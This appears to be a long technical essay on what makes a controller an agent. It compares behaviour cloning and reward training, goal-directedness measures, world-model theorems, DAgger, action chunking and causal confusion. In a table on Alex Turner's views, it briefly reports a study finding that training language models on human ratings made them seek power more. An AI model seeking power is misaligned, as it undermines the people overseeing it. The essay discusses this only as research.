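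Cloned models still did better on the last task, placing the object. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 53 per cent of trials, though it grasped on request in only 5 per cent and never completed the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues suspect it did poorly on those two tasks because instructions such as "lift" are rare in its training data. They caution against a direct comparison, because π0.5 received written instructions and had extra training on data from the same type of robot.

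A simulated task in their study resembles the hill, because the arm had to go around a kitchen appliance to reach its goal. Predictors with fewer than 300 million parameters left the arm stuck on the wrong side, while larger ones learned to predict far enough ahead to find a way around. On the real robot, the larger models also recovered more reliably after approaching an object badly. These systems pass the planning test by construction, without having trained on reward.

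### Reward under another name

The reference value, the car's predictions and the goal photograph all determine which results count as better, so they look very much like rewards. In active inference, any reward r(s) can be turned into a prediction by having the model assign each sensation s a probability proportional to e^r(s). Surprise is then −r(s) plus a constant, so reducing surprise is the same as increasing reward. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012) uses the equivalence in the other direction, replacing cost functions with prior beliefs. Zholus and colleagues, describing their planner, call the negative of the distance to the goal image the "reward".

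A familiar puzzle about active inference is why a system that only has to avoid surprise wouldn't sit in a dark room. Friston and colleagues reply that this works for a while, as when people go to bed, but that a creature that stays in the dark eventually meets surprising states such as dehydration. Dehydration is surprising only to a creature whose model predicts that it will be hydrated, so here too the prediction already contains something like a preference.

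They concede that their training world contains an "implicit cost-function" and that one could say they did all the hard work in building it. They answer that the desired states are in the experimenters' minds, while the car only has to improve its model of what it senses. This is a good reason to deny that the car learned from reward, but an awkward defence of the car's agency, because it assigns the goal to the experimenters.

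Robot arms that plan support a better reply. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained only to predict the next frames, not to reach any particular goal. A photograph specifies the goal, and a different photograph produces different behaviour from the same parameters. Zholus and colleagues accordingly describe their predictor as goal-agnostic. R-Max, the planner that Butlin counts as an agent, uses a table of expected states and a table of rewards. V-JEPA 2-AC learns something like the table of expected states and receives a photograph in place of the table of rewards.

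That reply doesn't cover the 2009 car, whose destination was built into the world it was trained in. It better fits the car in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011), which receives a cost function when it has to act and finds its goal almost immediately, without learning the value of any state.

Controllers that don't plan can receive a goal at the time of use too. Octo takes a photograph as its goal, and its cloned policy maps the photograph and the current view straight to an action, without comparing predicted results. Engineers can also train a policy on reward with the goal as one of its inputs.

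The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that these systems need nothing like value, because something has to rank the possible results. It hardly affects the 1943 definition, which already required a goal. But it makes V-JEPA 2-AC a difficult case for Butlin's view. The system learned how actions change what a camera sees, and it uses that knowledge to pursue goals over many steps. It doesn't meet his definition, because its learning did not have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over an episode. He would have to say that an arm that plans its way to a goal isn't an agent, while DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, is one.

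### The thermostat

The thermostat meets the same definition as the planning arm because it supplies energy through the boiler, has a final condition to reach and responds to its distance from that condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could easily accept this, since they thought that machines and living organisms show the same broad classes of behaviour. They wrote about purpose rather than agency, but some researchers in artificial intelligence call thermostats agents. Dretske and Butlin deny that an ordinary thermostat acts, so for them any definition that includes it is too broad. The disagreement may come partly from different starting points. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have usually modelled agency on human intentional action, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms.

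Perceptual control theory offers a way to separate thermostats from organisms. A person sets a thermostat's reference from outside, whereas an organism generates its own references, with higher control loops setting them for lower ones. But a hobbyist could add a second loop to a thermostat that tracks the gas bill and lowers the temperature reference whenever spending exceeds a budget. The temperature reference would then come from inside the device, yet few people would think this made it an agent. The budget would still come from outside, but one could say something similar of an animal's need for water, which it inherits.

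Supporters can instead accept that a thermostat has a purpose, but distinguish grades of purpose. The 1943 essay separates an amoeba, which follows a source directly, from a cat that runs to where a mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target is harder still, because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target. On this scale, a thermostat ranks with the amoeba, and an arm that predicts the results of its own movements ranks much higher.

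On this account, cloned and reward-trained controllers can both be agents, and they differ in how well they correct errors and how far ahead they predict. Whether a cloned controller is an agent is therefore partly an experimental question, because a policy that copies its demonstrator accurately may still fail to correct its own mistakes once it starts to act.

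## The view that neither the reward nor the loop decides it

Some researchers think that neither reward in training nor feedback in use settles whether a controller is an agent, but they disagree about what does. Some ask how a system would respond if its actions had different effects, while others examine the finished policy and ignore how it was produced.

### What the word "agent" assumes

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, used to believe that reinforcement learning tends to create agents and supervised learning doesn't. In 2023 he argued that this belief came more from vocabulary than from evidence. Researchers were already calling policies agents by 1995, before deep learning, so they can't have based the word on studies of what today's training produces. He recommends saying "policy" until someone has found out how the policy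 works. He would call a policy's computation agentic if, for example, it planned towards an internally represented goal, which is close to what the planning test checks.

Turner then looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the word.

| Evidence that reward training produces agents | Turner's assessment |
|---|---|
| It works for video games and robots, which seem to need autonomous action | Weak |
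| It can strengthen behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip | Not strong, because this may only mean feedback in more situations |
| In many algorithms, the policy's current behaviour affects its later training data | Not strong, and his own thoughts about it were vague |
| One study reported that training language models on human ratings made them seek power more | Possibly persuasive, but he had only skimmed it |
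| Humans and other animals seem to learn in a similar way, and some humans are agentic | Some evidence |

He leaned towards thinking that reward training can combine a network's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals, but he didn't consider this established. Butlin's argument doesn't depend on the word either, but it concerns a policy's history, whereas Turner asks what happens inside the policy.

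One reply to Turner is that reward is sparse. Supervised learning corrects every output, so training soon removes anything like a goal that helps with some examples but hurts others. A robot rewarded only for finishing a task may get one score after hundreds of actions. It has to learn steps that lead to reward only later, but the score doesn't determine how it organises them, so internal goals have more room to develop. This argument depends on how tightly feedback constrains a policy, so it applies less to the heat pump, which receives a reward at every step. Its proponent still expects even frequent rewards to constrain a policy less than labels do.

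Another reply, which points in the opposite direction, is that imitation can pass on goal-directed behaviour before any reward training begins. Language models learn to imitate people, and people pursue goals. A robot trained to imitate a person who is trying to set a table might acquire some of that goal-directedness too.

### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition mentions neither reward nor feedback, and is meant to exclude systems that produce a good result by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to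 price.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the intended side with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It would also go left if the ice stayed the same and the cheese were usually on the left.

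The mouse can learn about such a change only if the change lasts many trials. Pushing the mouse sideways once would be a disturbance, and Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes to a single event from changes to the rule that produces the events. Their definition is therefore a form of the adaptation test.

The same kind of experiment can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned these comparisons into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They proved that the labels are correct under several assumptions. One of the more demanding is that every agent makes the best available choice after every change.

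By this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone converted the heater to cool the room. But its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reward-trained policies the same way. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The frozen policy alone generally isn't, though one that adapts through memory could be an exception.

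Butlin also thinks training matters, but he holds that a policy that has learned from reward remains an agent after engineers freeze it. Kenton and colleagues instead conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The paper's examples don't include a cloned controller, so applying its definition to one is an inference. Retraining on the old record in the miswired house produces the same cloned rule, so adding the training algorithm to the system isn't enough to make it adapt. The system must also include the resident, who can learn to reverse the orders and leave a new record to copy. Reward training needs only the chance to try orders in the miswired house. By this standard, neither installed thermostat is an agent, and the two methods differ in what must be added to the policy to make a system that adapts.

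Two members of the team later criticised the definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that the definition doesn't determine which variables describe rules, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and which describe events, such as where the mouse lands, so someone has to decide. If a modeller describes the same mouse without marking any variables as rules, the algorithm finds no agent.

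Kenton and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that the result depends on which variables the model includes. They analysed a common reinforcement learning design with two components. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses actions based on those predictions. If the model describes both components, the algorithm finds two agents, one with the goal of predicting accurately and the other with the goal of following the predictions. A coarser model of the same system contains a single agent with an incentive to influence the reward.

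### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices the observer makes. They start from an account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach it. To check these conditions, an observer must first choose a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. These four choices make up a reference frame.

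Whether a fixed policy adapts depends on what counts as adaptation. The heat pump's rule orders −4 when the room is 8 degrees too warm and −2 when it is 4 degrees too warm. The rule adapts at every step if adaptation means any change of output in response to a change of input, but it never adapts if adaptation requires a new response to the same input, because it always orders −4 when the room is 8 degrees too warm. The cyberneticists and Kenton and colleagues can therefore disagree about whether a thermostat adapts even if they agree about everything it does.

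Abel and colleagues describe their case as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for engineering. Someone who needs to know whether a robot will cope with a worn joint has good reason to count only new responses as adaptation. Whether the robot adapts in that sense can then be judged from its behaviour.

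They mention one possible principle for choosing a frame, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps them predict its behaviour.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a policy's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. A utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, represents the goal. For a single decision, the score is

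MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/N)].

Here N is the number of available actions, E is the average over the situations s that the policy meets and the actions a it chooses, and π_β is the prediction based on the goal. That prediction gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). β sets how strongly expected utility affects the choice, so the prediction can fit a policy that pursues the goal imperfectly as well as one that pursues it perfectly. For a series of decisions, the calculation accounts for later steps and adds up the scores.

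In another mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best prediction has β = log 2 and also gives the mouse an 80 per cent probability of running towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

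The score depends on what a policy does in its environment, not on how it learned to do it. So a thermostat trained by imitation and one trained by reward get the same score if they run the same rule in the same house, although Butlin would count only one of them as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows towards it. They computed the best policy for goals of different sizes. The policy scored 37.8 when the gowas a single square and 18.9 when reaching any of four squares was enough. Many policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it.

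The researchers also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each policy. The resulting scores stayed between about 32 and 35 regardless of the goal's size. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the one in the reward predicted its behaviour better. The goal that best explains a policy's behaviour may therefore differ from the reward it maximises.

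A high score doesn't mean that a controller would adapt. Suppose a controller in an overly warm room can choose heating or cooling, and always chooses cooling. It scores 0.69 for the goal of comfort. If the wiring is reversed, the same choice always heats the room, but the score is still 0.69 because the worst possible policy scores as high as the best. MacDermott and colleagues describe a variant that gives such policies negative scores. They also warn that the measure covers only the situations a policy meets, and suggest that testing the policy under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from spurious ones.

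The choice of variables matters here too. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead proposes comparing the probability of obtaining a policy from a method that samples more goal-directed policies with the probability of obtaining it from a method that samples less goal-directed ones.

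A low score could also mean that a policy is pursuing a goal badly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined a policy's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had a language model move through a grid towards a goal and trained small networks, called probes, on its internal activity. From this activity, the probes recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal. In a version of the grid containing a key that opened nothing, the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the key in 17 per cent. Of its mistaken moves, 75 per cent were towards the key, an attraction that the success rate alone would not have revealed.

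MacDermott and colleagues report no test of their measure on a physical controller. Computing it requires running different policies in the controller's environment, which they expect may be impractical for systems with many variables.

### What a competent policy must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any policy that can achieve enough multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, however it was trained. The model is an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of a, s and s′.

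The policy in the theorem receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the policy must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best achievable one. The theorem also assumes that the policy involves no randomness and observes the environment fully. The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. It is then possible to calculate an estimate of each probability P from the policy's choices alone, with an error of at most

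√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.22 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Policies that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

The proof works by giving the policy choices. Suppose a gripper picks up a peg with probability 0.7. An experimenter who can't look inside the policy asks it to succeed either in at most r of ten attempts or in more than r. Each option requires a different first action, so that action shows which one the policy has chosen. With r = 6, the best policy chooses more than 6 successes, which has a probability of 0.65. With r = 7, it chooses at most 7, which has a probability of 0.62. The switch between r = 6 and r = 7 shows that the median number of successes is 7, so the probability of a pickup is about 0.7. The experimenter can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and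 result.

This argument doesn't depend on reward, so a cloned controller that met the conditions would also contain a model. The conditions exclude most simple controllers, such as a thermostat with one fixed target, which doesn't accept goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that a policy that is perfect at goals for the next step but fails at longer ones need not contain a model, because it only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, not estimate how likely it is to succeed.

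The theorem shows that the model can be recovered from the policy, but Richens and colleagues note that the policy might not use it to plan, so the theorem doesn't show that a policy passes the planning test. It also doesn't imply that the policy can adapt, because it covers only new goals in an unchanged environment. They argue that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, so a policy could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still fail in the miswired house.

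The researchers trained policies in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using experience recorded while actions were chosen at random. The policies failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The researchers could still extract fairly accurate models, and the average error fell as the policies learned to achieve longer goals. None of the training data came from the policies' own actions, so interaction during training wasn't necessary, at least in this small environment.

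Real controllers fit the assumptions poorly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of them by extending the result to randomized policies and to environments they observe only partly. It also reduces the number of goals a policy must be able to achieve. The proof still needs a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. A robot's joints move continuously and wear out, and a robot that breaks a glass can't return to the state in which the glass was whole.

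Neither paper extracts a model from a physical controller. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, using probes instead of the theorem's method. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. Its developers trained it by behaviour cloning, but Molinari and colleagues describe it as trained with reinforcement learning because they consider cloning a special case of it. Their description illustrates Turner's complaint about the field's vocabulary.

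Researchers trained probes on 400 episodes of LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, to predict how a cloned controller's encoding of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Probes that read the network's intermediate activity made better predictions than probes that read only its encoding of the current scene, for all four intervals and all four groups of tasks. A cloned controller can therefore carry information about what will happen next. But each episode shows only what followed the actions taken in it, so a probe could succeed by detecting which movement was coming and what usually follows it. A model in Richens and colleagues' sense would also predict the results of movements the controller would never choose.

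## Errors that grow when a cloned controller acts on its own

A cloned policy often can't steer once it runs in a loop, although it should be able to if acting on feedback is enough for agency. Cloning trains a policy on the states that the demonstrator visited, but when the policy acts, its own commands determine which states come next. A small mistake can move a robot arm slightly away from any state in the demonstrations. The policy is more likely to make another mistake there, which moves the arm further away. Roboticists call this compounding error.

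The cloned thermostat avoids the problem because the rule it learned, u = −0.5x, works at every temperature, including those missing from the record. A network that steers a car from camera images may copy the demonstrator almost perfectly in the middle of the lane but steer absurdly at the kerb.

### How a 1 per cent error rate can ruin an episode

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. The clone chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the clone's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as εT².

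Until its first mistake, the clone does what the demonstrator would have done. After that, nothing in the record constrains it, so in the worst case it loses 1 at every remaining step, for a total of up to T. The chance of a first mistake during the episode is at most εT. Multiplying this chance by the maximum loss of T gives a bound of εT².

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and an episode of T = 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100, the whole episode. This happens to a delivery robot that always turns the wrong way at the first door but would copy the demonstrator perfectly everywhere else on the route. It is wrong in only one of the demonstrator's 100 states, yet it spends all 100 steps in the wrong corridor. If the robot instead has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at every step and never recovers from one, it loses about 37 steps on average, compared with 1 if mistakes had no lasting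 effect.

### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, which collects data in the states where a clone goes wrong.

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner clones the record.
2. The learner's policy performs the task. In some versions, the demonstrator takes over at random for a share of the steps, and this share shrinks from round to round.
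3. The demonstrator labels every state in the new run with the action it would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set and returns to step 2.

After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that performed best in validation.

For DAgger, ε is the error rate in the states that the learner's own policy visits. The bound on extra cost also depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from starting with an episode that the demonstrator controls throughout and handing the steps to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds cost only when the learner chooses wrongly, and then at most u, so it adds at most uε on average, or uεT over T steps.

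In the example, that is 1 if u = 1 and 5 if u = 5. The improvement depends on whether the demonstrator can recover quickly. If one wrong turn sends a car off a cliff, u is about as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can represent a policy that copies the demonstrator well in all the states the learner visits during training. The number of training rounds required grows roughly in proportion to uT.

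Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear rule learned to predict it from a small image. Further laps of demonstration did not make the cloned policy fall less often, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With one lap of data per round, DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a second game, the cloned character often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator had always jumped well before reaching them, while DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck.

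The learner receives no reward and never observes the cost, yet the bound holds for every cost between 0 and 1. DAgger's success therefore shows that a controller can learn to correct its own mistakes without reward, but a demonstrator must stay available and know what to do in states that competent demonstrators rarely enter.

### When cloning escapes the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for length isn't inevitable, though the εT² bound had made cloning look unsuitable for long tasks. They considered whole episodes instead of single steps. Let p be the chance that the clone disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in an episode. In the other episodes the clone does exactly as well as the demonstrator, so its average extra loss per episode is at most pT. The value of p is the same whichever of them is acting, because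 they produce the same states until they first disagree.

An error rate of 1 per cent can occur with very different values of p. The robot that always turns the wrong way at the first door has p = 1 and can lose all 100 steps. A robot that is wrong throughout one episode in a hundred and right in all the others has p = 0.01, so it loses at most 1 step on average.

Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the logarithmic penalty keeps p small. With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

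8R · log(2N/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where R is the range of the total reward. The number of steps doesn't appear. For a million candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations limit the shortfall to a tenth of R, whether each demonstration lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The result requires that the demonstrator's own rule be among the candidates and that the demonstrator always take the same action in the same state. The policy should also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical policies do, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length of the task. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

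Under these conditions, no interactive method does better than cloning on every problem, though interaction can help on particular ones. Foster and colleagues constructed a task in which the demonstrator's first move follows a complicated pattern, but any wrong first move is easy to correct with the second. A clone has to learn the pattern, while a DAgger learner only has to learn the correction. A follow-up paper, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), argues for interaction when the demonstrator's feedback is noisy.

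Foster and colleagues also cloned a controller for a simulated walking figure. The demonstrator was a small network trained on reward, and the clone had the same architecture, so it could represent the demonstrator's rule. With rewards scaled to keep the total comparable, the clone's shortfall in reward did not grow as the walks got longer.

### Actions on a continuous scale

The guarantee is useful if the clone matches the demonstrator exactly in most episodes, which is a reasonable aim when the actions are button presses. But steering angles are continuous, so a clone can come within a thousandth of a degree of the demonstrator's angle every time without ever matching it exactly. Then p = 1, and the guarantee is not useful.

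Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially in such systems, even if disturbances die away by themselves and the demonstrator follows a smooth, fixed rule. The theorem covers clones that are also smooth and use only the current state, provided that any random noise in their actions has the same distribution in every state. On the hardest problems, the error of these clones when they act on their own for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable copying error, up to a ceiling. For T = 100, 1.05^T is about 130.

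The proof uses two systems, each with variables x and y, that resemble the correctly wired and miswired houses. Near the target, the demonstrations vary only y and leave x at 0, so they look the same in both systems and don't show how to respond to x. A small copying error elsewhere pushes x away from 0. If the clone has copied the response to y and responds to x with the order ax, each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in one version of the first system and by −0.875 + a in the second.

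| Response a | Factor in the first system | Factor in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5, the first system's demonstrator | 0 | −2.375 |
| 0.875, the second system's demonstrator | 2.375 | 0 |
| −0.3125, the best compromise | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

Each demonstrator removes the error in its own system in one step, but its rule would make the other system unstable. Under the best compromise between the two rules, the error grows by 19 per cent per step in both systems, or about 31-fold in 20 steps. Both systems would settle if the controller did nothing, so the instability comes from the loop between the system and an imperfect policy.

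The theorem applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations and produces a policy of this kind. That includes offline reinforcement learning, because knowing the reward doesn't reveal which system the controller is in. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result for systems that are unstable without control, like a pole balanced on its end. With enough variables, there are such systems in which the error can double at every step for any policy learned without interaction, even one with a memory.

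They also found that a clone's error grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably brings the system back to it. Adding random noise to the demonstrator's commands can sometimes provide this spread. Memory can also help. In a one-variable version of the problem, a controller can work out which system it is in from the effect of its first command, much as the heat pump controller that estimates b does.

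The researchers simulated one of their hard problems. As training went on, the ordinary clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when it controlled the system rose. Policies that carried out several actions before taking a new observation avoided the exponential growth in error.

### Committing to several actions at once

Robot engineers had already adopted that remedy. In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the best cloned policies commit to between half a second and a second of movement, during which they can't react to anything.

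In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) studied why this helps. They programmed a demonstrator to move a simulated robot arm as a person would, along smooth paths, with varied grasps and speeds and occasional mistakes followed by recoveries. The simulator produced fresh demonstrations throughout training, so the policies had effectively unlimited data. The tasks included putting a block in a given place and moving a disk from one peg to another.

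On both tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step, 50 times a second, failed almost completely, while those that committed to 25 steps at a time, or half a second, succeeded. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, and neither can slow computing, because the simulation pauses while the policy computes. The gap is much smaller in older benchmarks with programmed demonstrators, whose actions depend less on what they were doing a moment earlier.

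Park and Levine considered two explanations. One is compounding error, because a policy that chooses more often has more chances to go wrong. The other is that demonstrators follow plans that the current state doesn't reveal. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the example of people opening a drawer with a robot arm. They paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. The scene hardly changed during the pause, so a policy given only the current scene can't determine how long it has waited. It learns to wait or pull with some probability, and may pull too early. A policy that commits to a sequence of actions can include the whole pause.

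Delayed policies help separate the explanations. They choose an action at every step, but they base it on an observation made several steps earlier. If chunking helped only by reducing the number of decisions, a delayed policy should do no better than an ordinary one. Lazzati and colleagues compared success rates after training on human demonstrations.

| Simulated tasks | New action at every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
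|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| LIBERO-10 | 20% | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| Hanging a tool | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

In the last column, the policy draws a new delay at random for each action. Lazzati and colleagues think this works because it combines predictions from several moments, much as averaging several models improves a forecast. On Park and Levine's block task, a policy with random delays of 0 to 9 steps also performed well, though not as well as one with 25-step chunks.

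The success of delayed policies doesn't rule out compounding error, because using old observations can reduce it. Earlier states have had less time to drift from the demonstrator's path, so they are more like the policy's training data. For smooth systems, Lazzati and colleagues proved that errors can grow like 2^T when a policy uses only the current state, while chunks or delays of k steps limit the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 20 and k = 10, 2^T is about a million and (k + 1)^(T/k) is 121.

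Park and Levine tested the hidden-plan explanation by making the demonstrator draw a new random plan at every step, so that its next action depended only on the current state. The gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. Zeng and colleagues found that the demonstrator had a larger effect. When their demonstrator had no memory, policies generally did best by taking a new observation at every step. On a furniture assembly task, measures to reduce compounding error, including a form of DAgger, changed the best commitment length much less than changing the demonstrator did.

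### More history, lower loss, worse control

Showing a policy its recent history can supply missing information about the past, but it doesn't always make the policy act better. Park and Levine gave their policies the previous 24 states as well as the current one. The policies predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but could perform worse when they acted. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the poor record of such policies to too little data, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. That can't be the full explanation, because Park and Levine's policies had unlimited data.

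Park and Levine suggest two other explanations but don't decide between them. The policy may learn to repeat its previous action, which is an example of causal confusion, or a longer input may give it more ways to encounter something unfamiliar.

More encouragingly, Zeng and colleagues found that policies no longer benefited from committing to several actions when they had a long enough history and a network design that processed it better. Policies that took a new observation at every step performed best. Zeng and colleagues used camera images and a few hundred or more demonstrations per task, whereas Park and Levine mainly used exact positions and unlimited data. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters to the result.

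Other results in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* also show that how accurately a policy copies demonstrations is a poor guide to how well it performs the task. Success held steady or kept rising after the error on held-out demonstrations had started to grow. On one block task, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly better than policies trained on 50,000 from the same source, and using networks four times larger did not remove the effect. Performance on such simple tasks kept improving as networks grew to about half a billion parameters.

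Park and Levine also rescaled the policies' inputs without changing the information in them. Training and validation errors were almost identical, but success rates differed greatly. They then ran the clones on the disk task and, at each state the clones reached, compared their choice with a fresh plan from the demonstrator. The difference between the two tracked success better than the error on recorded demonstrations did. Park and Levine suspect that overfitting can help because it makes a clone follow the nearest demonstration closely and so stay in familiar states. They haven't measured this, and they have no firm explanation for why more data can hurt.

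### Feedback that doesn't correct

These findings are evidence against the simplest version of the view that feedback is enough. On Park and Levine's two tasks, the policies that received the most feedback failed, although they had learned from the same demonstrator as the policies that succeeded. Responding to its situation 50 times a second therefore does not ensure that a policy can steer.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that they never counted every feedback loop as purposeful, and that a policy doesn't qualify if its responses carry it away from the goal. They also allowed for short actions that aren't corrected once begun, such as the snake's strike. A policy that commits to half a second of actions at a time still takes a new observation up to 50 times in the longest episodes of the block task. But it can't correct for a push between observations, so its success on an undisturbed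 task is weak evidence of how well it would do in the disturbance test.

This reply saves the definition, but it means that we can't tell whether a clone is an agent from whether it runs in a loop or how accurately it predicts the demonstrator. We have to let it act and see whether it recovers. Zeng and colleagues' results give defenders more support, suggesting that frequent feedback does help a clone that can remember what it was doing.

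Zeng and colleagues also observe that the best policies in reinforcement learning take new observations as often as possible. This need not be due to reward, since the same is true in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the system and may have had no training at all. Unlike a plain clone, these controllers all have information about what their own actions do. Reinforcement learning and DAgger get it from practice, and model predictive control gets it from the model.

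## Learning the wrong cause of the demonstrator's action

A clone can also fail in situations that resemble its training data, because it has learned to respond to the wrong thing. Suppose a driver brakes whenever someone steps into the road, and a light on the dashboard comes on just after she presses the pedal. A clone is trained on video of her driving that shows both the road and the dashboard. In most frames where she brakes, the light is already on, so the clone can predict her actions well by braking when the light is on. When this clone drives, it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does. A second clone, trained on the same video with the dashboard covered, has to respond to the pedestrian instead and drives well.

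The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion means predicting the demonstrator's action from something that accompanies the action but does not cause it.

Testing the clone on recordings doesn't reveal the mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, which makes 20 errors, or 98 per cent accuracy. A rule based on the road ahead that is wrong in one frame in 20 is only 95 per cent accurate. Training therefore favours the light, and so does testing on held-out recordings, where the light still follows the pedal.

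The link breaks when the clone takes over the pedal, because the light then depends on the clone instead of on a driver who is watching the road. Switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes would have exposed the problem, but ordinary recordings contain no such experiments. De Haan and colleagues point out that it is impossible in general to infer causes from observation alone.

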